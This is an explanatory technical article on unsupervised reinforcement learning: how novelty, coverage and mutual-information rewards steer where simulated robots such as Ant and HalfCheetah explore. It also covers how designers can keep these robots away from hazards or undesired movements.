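# Controlling where unsupervised reinforcement learning agents explore

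## Exploration without a task reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. In unsupervised reinforcement learning, the environment gives no task reward. Instead, a formula computes the reward from the agent's own experience, such as how unfamiliar a situation is. Researchers use this training as preparation, because a robot that has already practised many ways of moving should need less training to learn a specific task later. But a formula that rewards variety also rewards falling over and going places where the robot's owner does not want it.

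### States, actions and rewards

Much of this research uses the simulated Ant robot, so it serves as the example here. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, the simulation's reference documentation, describes a torso with four legs and eight motorised hinges. A state describes the robot at one moment, including the torso's height and orientation, the angles of the joints, and how fast everything is moving. An action is a list of eight numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. The policy, written π(a | s), is the rule that turns a state s into an action a, in practice a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, by default at most 1,000 steps for Ant. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

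In the ordinary Ant task, the reward at each step is the robot's forward speed, plus 1 if the robot is "healthy", minus a penalty for large torques. Healthy essentially means that the torso's height is between 0.2 and 1.0. The episode ends when the height leaves that range.

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) defines the unsupervised setting as a Markov decision process (the standard model in reinforcement learning) without a reward function. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A learning algorithm still needs something to maximise, so the researcher supplies an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the agent's own experience and not from a task. For example, the reward might be large in states that the agent has rarely visited.

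Deleting the task reward removes the health bonus and the torque penalty along with the goal. Park and colleagues also leave out early termination because they want to use no prior knowledge. The agent then treats a fallen ant like any other state, and quite possibly as a novel one.

*Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) points out that in many practical settings interaction with the environment is essentially free, while evaluating the reward takes human feedback. It is also hard to write a reward that produces the intended behaviour. The paper therefore divides training into an unsupervised stage and a supervised stage and introduces the task only in the second, so one unsupervised stage can serve many tasks.

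### Skills and their later use

A single policy that explores widely would be hard to reuse, because there would be no way to select a particular behaviour it had learned. Skill discovery addresses this by learning a set of different behaviours, called skills. The policy takes an extra input z, and each value of z selects a different skill. This skill-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, z), stores all the skills in one network. For example, the Ant might walk north with one value of z and east with another.

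The skill prior, p(z), is the distribution from which the algorithm draws z at the start of each training episode. The algorithm then holds z constant until the episode ends, so each episode uses one skill. Eysenbach and colleagues use a list of equally likely skills. Park and colleagues use lists for some robots (16 skills for HalfCheetah, 24 for Kitchen) and vectors for others (two numbers for Ant and Humanoid, four for Quadruped). They draw the vectors from a Gaussian distribution and rescale them to length 1. A two-number z is therefore a point on a circle, so Ant and Humanoid each have a continuum of skills.

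The simplest way to use the skills on a new task is to try them and keep the one with the highest return. Eysenbach and colleagues also trained the best skill further on the task reward. On HalfCheetah, Ant and a one-legged hopping robot, starting from this skill led to faster learning than starting from random weights. The comparison doesn't count the steps spent on the unsupervised stage, which they assume to be free or shared among many tasks.

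The other common approach is to train a higher-level controller, a second policy whose actions are choices of z. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the controller picks a skill every 25 steps for Ant and HalfCheetah and every 50 for Quadruped and Humanoid, while the skills stay frozen. The controller therefore makes eight decisions in a 200-step HalfCheetah episode, whereas an ordinary policy would make 200. Making fewer decisions helps when rewards are rare, as in their goal task, where the robot earns 10 points only when it reaches a target somewhere between −100 and 100 on a line. But the controller is limited to the frozen skills, so if every skill that covers ground does so by rolling, it can choose only the direction of the roll.

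The two stages can be combined. Wayfarer, the system in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), learns its skills (called options there) while it pursues a task, so the choices it makes for the task shape the experience it learns skills from. When the stages are separate, the agent learns skills before there is a task for which they could be useful or harmful.

### Entropy and mutual information

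Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before seeing its value. For the skill Z it is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z),

where the sum runs over all skills and the natural logarithm gives the answer in units called nats. With two equally likely skills, H(Z) = −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the prior picked one of the two 90% of the time, the entropy would fall to about 0.33. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of skills, 2 in the even case and about 1.4 in the lopsided one. Eysenbach and colleagues use this figure to check how many skills a method is still practising.

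Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Between the states visited, S, and the skill, Z, it is

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

where H(Z | S) is the uncertainty about the skill that remains, on average, after seeing a state. A small example from Eysenbach and colleagues has an agent on a square grid with two equally likely skills, one of which spends all its time in the top half and the other in the bottom half. A single look at the agent's position reveals the skill. H(Z | S) is then 0, and the mutual information is the full 0.69 nats. Now suppose that each skill strays into the other half a tenth of the time. Seeing the agent in the top half leaves odds of 90 to 10, the remaining uncertainty is 0.33, and the mutual information drops to about 0.37. If both skills roamed the whole grid evenly it would be 0.

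The mutual information between states and skills cannot exceed the entropy of the skill prior, so with 16 equally likely skills it is at most ln 16, about 2.77 nats. It can also be defined as the average of ln [p(s, z) / (p(s) p(z))], which compares how often a state and a skill occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Many skill-discovery methods train the policy to increase this mutual information.

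### The test environments

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few simulations. The first five rows below follow Park and colleagues' set-up. The last row follows the set-up in *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a method that steers skills with a small number of human labels.

| Environment | Body and surroundings | What the agent observes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Four-legged robot on an open plane | 29 numbers | 200 |
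| HalfCheetah | Running robot that moves along a line | 18 numbers | 200 |
| Quadruped | Four-legged robot on a coloured floor | 64 × 64 colour image | 400 |
| Humanoid | Human-shaped robot on a coloured floor | 64 × 64 colour image | 400 |
| Kitchen | Robot arm among household objects | 64 × 64 colour image | 50 |
| Safety Gym | Wheeled car on a floor with hazards | Sensor readings | 200 |

In a state-based environment, the agent receives positions, joint angles and speeds directly. In a pixel-based environment, it receives only a camera image of 12,288 colour values, from which it must work out where it is and what its limbs are doing. A plain floor looks the same everywhere, so researchers paint it with a colour gradient from which the agent can infer its location. Without such a cue, no agent could learn to avoid a particular part of the floor.

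State-based robots can have the same problem. By default the Ant observes 27 numbers, which do not include its x and y coordinates; the 29-number version adds them. Eysenbach and colleagues report an ant with 111 observation dimensions, which matches the 27 defaults plus the 84 contact forces that older versions of the simulation supplied. Results on "Ant" from different papers may therefore come from agents with quite different observations. The cheetah varies as well. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains one from camera images in a different simulation suite.

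The Kitchen environment tests manipulation. The Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen* page describes an arm with nine degrees of freedom and lists tasks for it. Park and colleagues count how many of six tasks the skills happen to complete: moving the kettle, opening the microwave, flipping the light switch, opening a sliding cabinet, opening a hinged cabinet, and turning on the bottom burner.

Only Safety Gym had hazards from the start. OpenAI released this suite in 2019 to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. Its hazards are circles on the floor that have no physical effect on the robot. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the simulator by default reports a cost of 1 at each step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a circle, and keeps this cost separate from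 the task reward. The standard suite rearranges the layout for every episode so that agents cannot succeed by memorising a route. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a Safety Gym navigation task with eight randomly placed hazards. Luan and colleagues instead place the hazards at random once per experiment and keep them fixed, so their agent can learn a fixed map, which is easier than recognising a hazard wherever it appears.

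The original Safety Gym had only rudimentary support for camera images. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), adds more realistic visual tasks, including a construction site with obstacles and a race track where the agent has to keep off the grass. Luan and colleagues use the state-based Safety Gym, but for their camera tests they mark out forbidden regions on the floors of the Quadruped and Humanoid environments.

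### What a designer may want to control

Unsupervised agents learned undesirable skills from early on. Eysenbach and colleagues' HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, but also to flip and fall over. Kim and colleagues found that METRA's Quadruped moved mainly by rolling. They note that rolling or flipping could damage a physical robot, and that a navigating robot must avoid pitfalls and private property. Luan and colleagues add that exploring irrelevant regions wastes computation even when it causes no damage.

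Whether a behaviour is undesirable depends on the person judging it. Park and colleagues cite a backflip as evidence that their method finds diverse behaviour, while Kim and colleagues list backflipping among the unsafe behaviours to suppress. Both positions are reasonable, because a reward for variety does not specify which differences a person wants. That information has to come from outside the reward, and methods that add it are called guided skill discovery.

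The most obvious thing to control is where the agent goes. In one of Luan and colleagues' Ant tasks, the agent must stay out of four circles of radius 12, so its x and y coordinates are enough to determine whether a state is forbidden.

How an agent moves is a separate target for control from where it goes. The same researchers count a HalfCheetah as flipped when its pitch angle passes 90 degrees in either direction, wherever it is on the line. A map of forbidden places cannot express this rule, because a standing robot and a fallen one can occupy the same spot. An agent can meet one requirement and fail the other, for example by rolling around inside the permitted area or walking upright into a hole.

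For both places and movements, it also matters whether the designer cares only about the finished skills or also about what happens while the agent learns them. Ray and colleagues observe that an agent learning by trial and error will sometimes try harmful things. This usually doesn't matter in a simulator, but they expect more training to move into the real world, where it could be catastrophic. They therefore measure both the final policy's costs and the average cost per step over all of training.

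The two figures can differ widely. In COLLIE, the first human labels arrive after 2,000 rounds of eight episodes each, so the agent explores for 16,000 episodes without guidance. Even if its final skills avoid every hole, it may have visited holes many times during training. State coverage, the number of distinct floor cells an agent visits, is ambiguous in the same way. Park and colleagues compute one version from 48 fresh runs of the current skills and another from every training run up to that point. A hazard count based only on the fresh runs would miss the hazards the robot encountered while learning.

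## Choosing a novelty or coverage reward

A practitioner first has to decide which intrinsic reward to train on. The simplest ones use no skill input z and reward the agent for reaching states that are hard to predict, unfamiliar or far from earlier ones. These three criteria can lead an agent to quite different places, even though they sound similar.

### Prediction error

A network trained to predict what happens next tends to be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so its prediction error can serve as a novelty reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) argues against predicting camera images directly. Its example is an agent looking at leaves in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it.

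Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts learned features of the image instead. It trains three networks on each transition from a state s, through an action a, to the next state s′:

- An encoder turns the two states into lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′).
- An inverse model guesses from these two lists which action the agent took. The encoder learns from the errors of this guess, so it has no incentive to keep details that are unrelated to the agent's actions.
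- A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and a.

The reward is the forward model's error,

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. As the agent repeats a transition, the forward model improves and the reward for that transition shrinks, so the agent has to go elsewhere to earn more.

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, does not predict the future at all. It uses a target network f with random weights that never change. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output on the states the agent has visited, and the reward is its remaining error:

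r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The target's output can be arbitrary, as long as it is a fixed function of the state, so that the error is small for states like those seen before and larger for others. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the second network mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the lower the network's error on new examples of it. The error therefore works roughly like a visit count for situations that never repeat exactly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the method by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which is meant to make the bonus more consistent.

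### Disagreement between models

A third reward compares several predictions with each other. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five forward models from different starting weights and on different random samples of the agent's experience. Where the agent has plenty of data, the models agree. Where it has little, they don't. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

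r = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μₖ is the prediction of model k, μ̄ is the average prediction and K is the number of models. (The 2019 paper divides by K, which only changes the scale.)

This formula does not contain the actual next state, so an agent can compute the reward for an action before taking it. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) use this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Their agent, Plan2Explore, learns a world model, a network that predicts how a compact summary of the camera image will change. Training repeats four steps:

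1. Train the world model on all experience so far.
2. Train the five small prediction models on the same experience.
3. Train the policy inside the world model, on imagined sequences, to reach states where the five models disagree.
4. Run the policy in the real environment and add the results to the experience.

ICM and RND can only score a state after the agent has reached it, by which time it is less novel. Plan2Explore directs the agent toward states with high predicted novelty.

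### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The last of these rewards needs no prediction. Liu and Abbeel's APT (active pre-training, 2021) compares a state with a sample of earlier states and rewards it for being far from the closest ones. In a common form,

r(s) = ln(1 + average distance from s to its k nearest neighbours),

with distances measured between learned features of the states. Neighbours are close together where the agent has been often and far apart where it has rarely been. The average logarithm of these distances therefore estimates the entropy of the visited states, up to constants, and an agent that maximises the reward spreads its visits out.

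For example, suppose the state is a robot's position on a line, k is 2, and the earlier positions are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. At 1.5, the two nearest neighbours are each 0.5 away, so the reward is ln 1.5, or 0.41. At 7, they are 3 and 4 away, so the average is 3.5 and the reward is ln 4.5, or 1.50. The agent therefore earns more reward by going into the gap between 3 and 10. Once the sample contains two visits to 7, the reward for another visit there is ln 1, or 0.

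Suppose the state also includes the speed of one leg joint, which was 0 in all five earlier states. A robot that stays at 1.5 and swings the joint at speed 4 is √(0.5² + 4²) = 4.03 from its two nearest neighbours. It earns ln 5.03, or 1.62, more than it would get for walking to 7. Only two of the 29 numbers in the Ant state are floor coordinates.

### Unpredictable noise

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep repeating an action forever if its outcome is random. Suppose an action flips a coin, and the next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 every time, so the reward for flipping the coin never shrinks, however long the agent trains. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent never leaves a television showing static.

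It also happens without a television. Burda and colleagues ran an agent with a prediction-error reward on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in a version that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not know whether one more step would take it across, so the error never went away. Its average final score was 400, against 8,152 for the RND agent. (Both agents also received the game's own reward.)

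ICM's features help with noise that the agent can't influence. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the image with white noise in a 3D maze with a reward at the goal, the ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. But the features don't help when the agent's own actions produce the noise, because representing the noise then helps the inverse model predict those actions. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed learning, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

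Disagreement should do better, because in the coin example all five models eventually predict 0.5 and their variance falls to 0, even though every prediction is still wrong. RND avoids one source of the problem because its target is a fixed function of the state, with no random outcome to predict. But random images can still be unfamiliar inputs. Nearest-neighbour rewards have the same difficulty, since a screen of fresh static is far from every stored image.

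Hou, An and Du (2025) compared rewards of all these kinds in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, using MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley where the state is the car's position and speed. They placed three rewards at random locations and measured the share of 100 state-space cells that each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. Their nearest-neighbour method was EDT rather than APT. EDT compares a state only with others from the same episode and measures distance in time steps.

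| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Nearest neighbour (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

The last row, learning progress, is Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards improvement in prediction. A second network estimates the forward model's error before its latest update, and the reward is how much the error has fallen since. Predictions of pure noise don't improve, so noise earns no reward. Noise reduced this method's coverage the least, but without noise it covered less than disagreement. Its lead over disagreement under noise is uncertain, because each method had five runs and the standard deviation for learning progress under noise was almost 15 points. ICM's loss of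 coverage is much too large to be chance. Disagreement still lost a third of its coverage, so the argument that it ignores noise holds only once the models have seen enough data.

This problem hardly matters in an environment with little randomness, but ICM would be a risky choice for a robot with a camera in a building where people walk past.

### Novelty near hazards

None of these rewards accounts for harm, and hazards are often novel. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND reward over an episode of Montezuma's Revenge and found that many of its spikes came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. After an agent had collected the game rewards it could reliably get, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest this may be because dangerous states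 are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

A novelty reward can also teach an agent to avoid dying. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with only the ICM reward, and it learned to dodge and kill enemies although nothing rewarded it for surviving. They attribute this to death cutting the agent off from new parts of the game.

This kind of caution depends on what happens when an episode ends. If death stops the intrinsic reward, the agent has a reason to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues found that RND explored more rooms when novelty after a "game over" still counted towards the return, so that an agent that died lost only the time it took to get back. Many robot simulations have no death at all, and a hazard circle on the floor with no physical effect gives a novelty-seeking agent no reason to stay out.

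### Supplying a target distribution

State marginal matching lets the designer say how much time the agent should spend in each state. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, write ρ(s) for the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, and p*(s) for the share that the designer wants. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of mismatch that is 0 only when they are equal. This amounts to maximising the average of

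r(s) = ln p*(s) − ln ρ(s).

The agent receives a positive reward for states it visits less often than the target distribution specifies, and a negative reward for states it visits more often. If the target is uniform, the objective reduces to maximising the entropy of the visited states, which is also APT's aim.

The reward depends on the policy's own behaviour, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It fits a density model to all the states visited so far, then trains the policy on the reward derived from that model. It keeps every policy from training, and the agent picks one at random for each episode. Without this averaging over policies, the policy in a small grid world kept switching between the left and right halves. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-error methods have a related defect. Once the prediction model has fully learned a deterministic environment, the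 reward is 0 everywhere and the final policy has no reason to explore.

To keep the agent away from a hazard, the designer gives the hazard a low target density. Suppose 10 of a floor's 100 cells are hazardous. Under a uniform target, the agent should spend 10% of its time in the hazard. If each hazardous cell gets a hundredth of the density of a safe cell, the share falls to 0.1/90.1, or about 0.11%. In episodes of 200 steps, that is an average of one hazardous step every four or five episodes.

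So a low target density still gives the agent a positive reward for entering the hazard if it enters less often than the target. This incentive is weak. An agent that covers the 90 safe cells evenly and never enters the hazard falls short of the optimum by only 0.001 nats, while one that covers all 100 cells evenly falls short by 0.36 nats. A target density of exactly 0 would forbid entry, but its logarithm is minus infinity, so in practice the designer has to choose a finite penalty.

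Lee and colleagues tried this kind of target on a simulated robot arm with a block on a table. They asked for uniform coverage, with low density on states where the block had fallen off. The agent covered the positions of the block and gripper at least as evenly as the other exploration methods did. In a separate test, they asked for the block to spend more time on the left half of the table. State marginal matching and a simple visit-count bonus both came about twice as close to this target as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. No method matched it fully, so a designer can't assume that the agent will visit states in the requested proportions.

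Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) used the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* to collect training data for a point robot that must get around a block. They based the target only on the distance to the goal, and the agent got stuck on the block, so they had to add a penalty for touching it and a bonus for reaching the goal. In the formula, subtracting a penalty c from the reward in some region is the same as multiplying the target density there by e^−c, before rescaling the density to sum to 1. A penalty of 5, for example, cuts the density to 0.7% of its previous value.

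Both experiments describe the state by positions and similar quantities. With camera images, ρ is hard to estimate because, as Pathak and colleagues note, a statistical model of which states occur is hard to build for high-dimensional inputs. The target p* is also hard to write. A designer can easily mark circles on a floor plan, but no simple rule on an image's colour values can determine whether the robot is inside one. A uniform target isn't a safe default either, because almost all possible combinations of pixel values look like static, which the robot's camera will never show. The designer needs a function that turns an image into a position or a judgement of safety, and building that function is most of the work.

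### Floor coverage and later task reward

How well do these rewards work when there is no hazard to avoid? The answer depends on the measure.

Park and colleagues compared ICM, RND, APT, disagreement and two related methods with METRA, which rewards skills for travelling far apart. They ran each method with 8 random seeds and compared total state coverage over all of training. This measure favours the novelty methods because it counts every place they visit during training, even if no single policy reaches them all. METRA still had the best coverage in most environments. The novelty methods did particularly badly on the state-based Ant and the pixel-based Humanoid. They did decently in the Kitchen, where most reached the maximum total task coverage, so the researchers switched to stricter measures there.

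Their explanation, as in the joint-speed example above, is that a robot with many joints has practically endless combinations of angles, positions and speeds, so it can keep finding new ones without going anywhere. In the videos, the novelty agents mostly move chaotically, which fits this explanation. A direct test would be to compute the novelty reward from the floor coordinates alone. That would break Park and colleagues' rule against prior knowledge, but a designer who knows that location is what matters doesn't need to follow that rule.

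The comparison also measures training in wall-clock hours rather than environment steps. Park and colleagues chose this because the underlying algorithms differ so much. On images, the novelty methods use a world model called Dreamer, while METRA learns without one. METRA makes only one network update for every 16 environment steps on Quadruped and Humanoid, and they say it could use its experience more efficiently. This matters little in their experiments because simulated steps are fast. The ranking could be different on a physical robot, where each step takes real time and causes wear.

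Novelty methods do well on another measure, the task reward an agent earns after fine-tuning on a specific task. The Unsupervised RL Benchmark, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores agents this way. Quessy and colleagues note that the original benchmark study found a large gap between agents that observe states and agents that observe images. By 2023, according to Park and colleagues, Dreamer versions of the novelty methods were the best on the benchmark's pixel version.

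Plan2Explore's own results also support this. Sekar and colleagues let the agent explore from images for 1,000 episodes before revealing the task. On 20 control tasks, it performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task reward throughout.

The two sets of results probably don't conflict. The tasks in Sekar and colleagues' experiments include standing, walking, running and flipping, which depend on knowing how the body responds to its motors. A world model can learn a good deal about that from chaotic movement on one spot, but much less about the rest of the floor. Disagreement is a reasonable starting point for a designer who wants a robot to learn new movements quickly, but a designer who needs the robot to travel can't count on a novelty reward over the full state to make it do so.

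## Training distinguishable skills with mutual information

Novelty rewards alone don't produce a set of skills. The classic objective for learning one is the mutual information between the skill and the states visited, which is high when someone watching the robot could tell which skill it was running. Skills can be easy to tell apart even if the robot barely moves, and much of the later research tries to fix this problem.

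### From mutual information to a reward

Mutual information can be split up in two ways, depending on whether one writes the joint probability p(s, z) as p(s) p(z | s) or as p(z) p(s | z):

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = H(S) − H(S | Z).

The version with H(Z) is large when there are many skills and the running skill can be identified from the states. The version with H(S) is large when the skills together visit many states but each skill alone visits few. The two versions are always equal, but they lead to different algorithms because they require estimating different quantities.

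Most methods start from H(Z) − H(Z | S). With a fixed prior, H(Z) is a known constant. H(Z | S) depends on p(z | s), the probability that skill z is running when the robot is in state s, and computing this would require knowing how often every skill visits every state. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, therefore train a network to estimate it. This network is the discriminator, written q(z | s). Its error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

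E[ln p(z | s)] = E[ln q(z | s)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)],

where E is the average over skills and states. The divergence is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on the mutual information, called the variational bound:

I(S; Z) ≥ E[ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)].

In the earlier grid example, the odds between two skills were 90 to 10 after seeing a state, and the mutual information was 0.368 nats. A discriminator that reports 90% for the likelier skill reaches this value. An overconfident one that reports 99% reaches only 0.224 nats, and the difference of 0.144 is the divergence.

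The expression inside the brackets needs only one state and one skill, so it can serve as a reward at each step:

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z).

With N equally likely skills, −ln p(z) equals ln N. The reward is therefore 0 when the discriminator gives every skill the same probability and ln N when it gives the correct skill a probability of 100%. With 16 skills, the reward is ln 8, or 2.08, if the correct skill gets a probability of 50%, and −1.83 if it gets 1%.

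Nothing in this derivation is specific to robots, and UpSkill (2026) applies the objective to get varied answers from language models.

### The DIAYN training loop

*Diversity Is All You Need*, or DIAYN for short, made this reward work on simulated robots with many joints. Eysenbach and colleagues repeat five steps:

1. Draw a skill z from a fixed prior in which all skills are equally likely.
2. Run the policy π(a | s, z) for one episode with that skill.
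3. Give each visited state the reward ln q(z | s) − ln p(z).
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adds a bonus for random actions.
5. Train the discriminator to predict z from the visited states.

The policy and the discriminator cooperate, because both do better when a skill is easy to recognise. This avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial training, where one network gains from the other's mistakes. Eysenbach and colleagues found that changing the random seed had little effect on the skills.

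Although the term −ln p(z) is a constant, it matters when the agent can end the episode. Without it, the reward is never positive, so the agent does best by ending the episode at once. Adding it makes the reward for each further step positive as long as the discriminator does better than chance. In a simulation that stops when the robot falls, this gives the agent a reason to stay upright.

*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested DIAYN on a one-legged hopping robot in two simulation suites. In OpenAI Gym, the episode ends when the robot loses its balance, while in the DeepMind Control Suite it always lasts 1,000 steps. In Gym, DIAYN earned more task reward than the curiosity method ICM, but an agent that received 1 point per step earned even more. In the DeepMind suite, DIAYN and the 1-point agent both earned almost nothing, while ICM did better. So at least some of the competent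 hopping in early Gym results probably came from the rule for ending episodes rather than from the search for diversity.

### VIC, DADS and CIC

Three related methods change what the network predicts, how the agent draws its skills, or both.

| Method | What the network learns | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| VIC (2016) | To infer the skill from the first and last states | Usually a list, with a learned prior |
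| DIAYN (2018) | To infer the skill from any single state | A list, with a fixed uniform prior |
| DADS (2019) | To predict the next state from the current state and the skill | A list or a short vector, with a fixed prior |
| CIC (2022) | To match pairs of successive states with skills | A vector of 64 numbers, with a fixed prior |

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), the oldest of these methods, gives its discriminator the start and end of each episode, so the route between them makes no difference. VIC also learns the prior, drawing a skill more often if it has earned a high reward. In Eysenbach and colleagues' derivation, the best prior draws each skill with probability proportional to e raised to its average ln q. A skill averaging −0.1 then gets about 7.4 (e²) times as much practice as one averaging −2.1, so the weaker skill has little chance to catch up. In their tests with 50 skills,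 learning the prior cut the effective number of skills by about a factor of ten.

VIC was also hard to train with neural networks. Gregor and colleagues got it to work with linear models and a small number of skills, but with neural networks it failed until they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) attributes the unstable training to the noisy reward. Gregor and colleagues' second algorithm drops the separate skill variable and has a network infer the agent's individual actions from the final observation. In a grid world of four rooms, 25 cells on each side, it reached 6.0 nats, which corresponds to about 403 places the agent could reliably reach. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that randomness in the environment biases this algorithm's reward,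 and corrected the bias with a model of the environment.

DADS, or Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills, uses the other decomposition. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, maximise the information that the skill gives about the next state s′ when the current state is already known:

I(S′; Z | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z).

They train a network q(s′ | s, z) to predict the next state under each skill. The reward compares this prediction with the average prediction for L other skills drawn at random:

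r = ln q(s′ | s, z) − ln [(1/L) Σ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)].

A transition earns a high reward if it is predictable for the current skill and unlikely under the others. After training, a planner can use the prediction network to simulate sequences of skills and execute the best one. With DADS skills, the Ant walked to goals without training on that task, and it got closer to them than a standard model-based method trained on those goals.

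Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) replaces the discriminator with a matching task. One network turns a pair of successive states into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the skill. Training makes the two lists similar if the skill produced that pair of states, and dissimilar otherwise. This works with much larger skill vectors than earlier methods used. Laskin and colleagues found that CIC performed best with skill vectors of 64 numbers and poorly with fewer than ten.

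### Why nearby skills score as well as distant ones

The mutual information bound does not include the distance between the places that skills reach. Suppose two equally likely skills take a robot to spots 1 cm apart, and the discriminator always identifies the skill with full confidence. The bound is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and it would be the same if the spots were 10 m apart. If the discriminator is right only 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence, the bound is 0.368 nats at either distance.

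Distance can still help indirectly by making mistakes rarer, but this benefit soon levels off. If the robot's stopping point scatters around each spot with a standard deviation of 2 mm and the spots are 1 cm apart, choosing the nearer spot is right 99.4% of the time, so the mutual information is at least 0.655 nats. Moving the spots 10 m apart can add at most 0.038 nats.

Adding skills raises the maximum mutual information, but an Ant can easily reach the maximum for 16 skills, ln 16 or 2.77 nats, by holding 16 recognisable poses at its starting point. Once the discriminator can tell the skills apart, the agent gets no extra reward for travelling further.

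Because DIAYN gives its reward at every step, it can even favour small movements. Suppose a skill earns nothing until the discriminator recognises it and 2.77 per step from then on. In a 200-step episode, a pose recognisable after 5 steps earns 541 in total, while a walk recognisable only after 50 steps earns 416. A robot that has not yet learned to walk also finds poses more easily than gaits.

Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference in states is enough to distinguish two skills, and they used the bonus for random actions to address this. A skill that acts randomly wanders, so it has to keep some distance from the other skills to remain recognisable. In a test with a point moving in a box, a larger bonus made the skills visit more varied states, until the randomness made them hard to tell apart. But the bonus only sets a minimum separation, about as large as the wandering,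 and this may be small for a heavy robot if random torques do little more than shake its legs.

In another DIAYN test, the agent starts in a narrow hallway that leads to a large room, and the skills learn to leave the hallway because they can't all differ inside it. That agent's position has only two coordinates, though. A robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds can make its skills differ without travelling. DIAYN's HalfCheetah did learn to run, but the mutual information objective gives running no advantage over any other recognisable behaviour.

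The other decomposition, H(S) − H(S | Z), has the same problem. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of four skills in a grid maze. In one set, each skill stays in its own cell, so H(S) is ln 4 and H(S | Z) is 0. In the other, each skill divides its time evenly between two cells of its own. This doubles the coverage and raises H(S) to ln 8, but it also raises H(S | Z) to ln 2, so the mutual information is still ln 4.

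A maze experiment in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), shows the same thing in practice. After 250,000 steps, DIAYN and DADS had learned paths that were easy to tell apart, but neither had reached the right-hand side of the maze. (With camera images there is a further failure, whose cause researchers dispute.)

### Low rewards in unfamiliar states

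The objective can also discourage exploration. The discriminator learns from states the agent has already visited, so in an unfamiliar state its guess is often close to chance and the reward is close to 0. If it confidently predicts the wrong skill, the reward is negative. In familiar states, an agent with 16 skills can earn up to 2.77 per step. The agent therefore learns to return to familiar states, even if the new area has room for many distinguishable skills.

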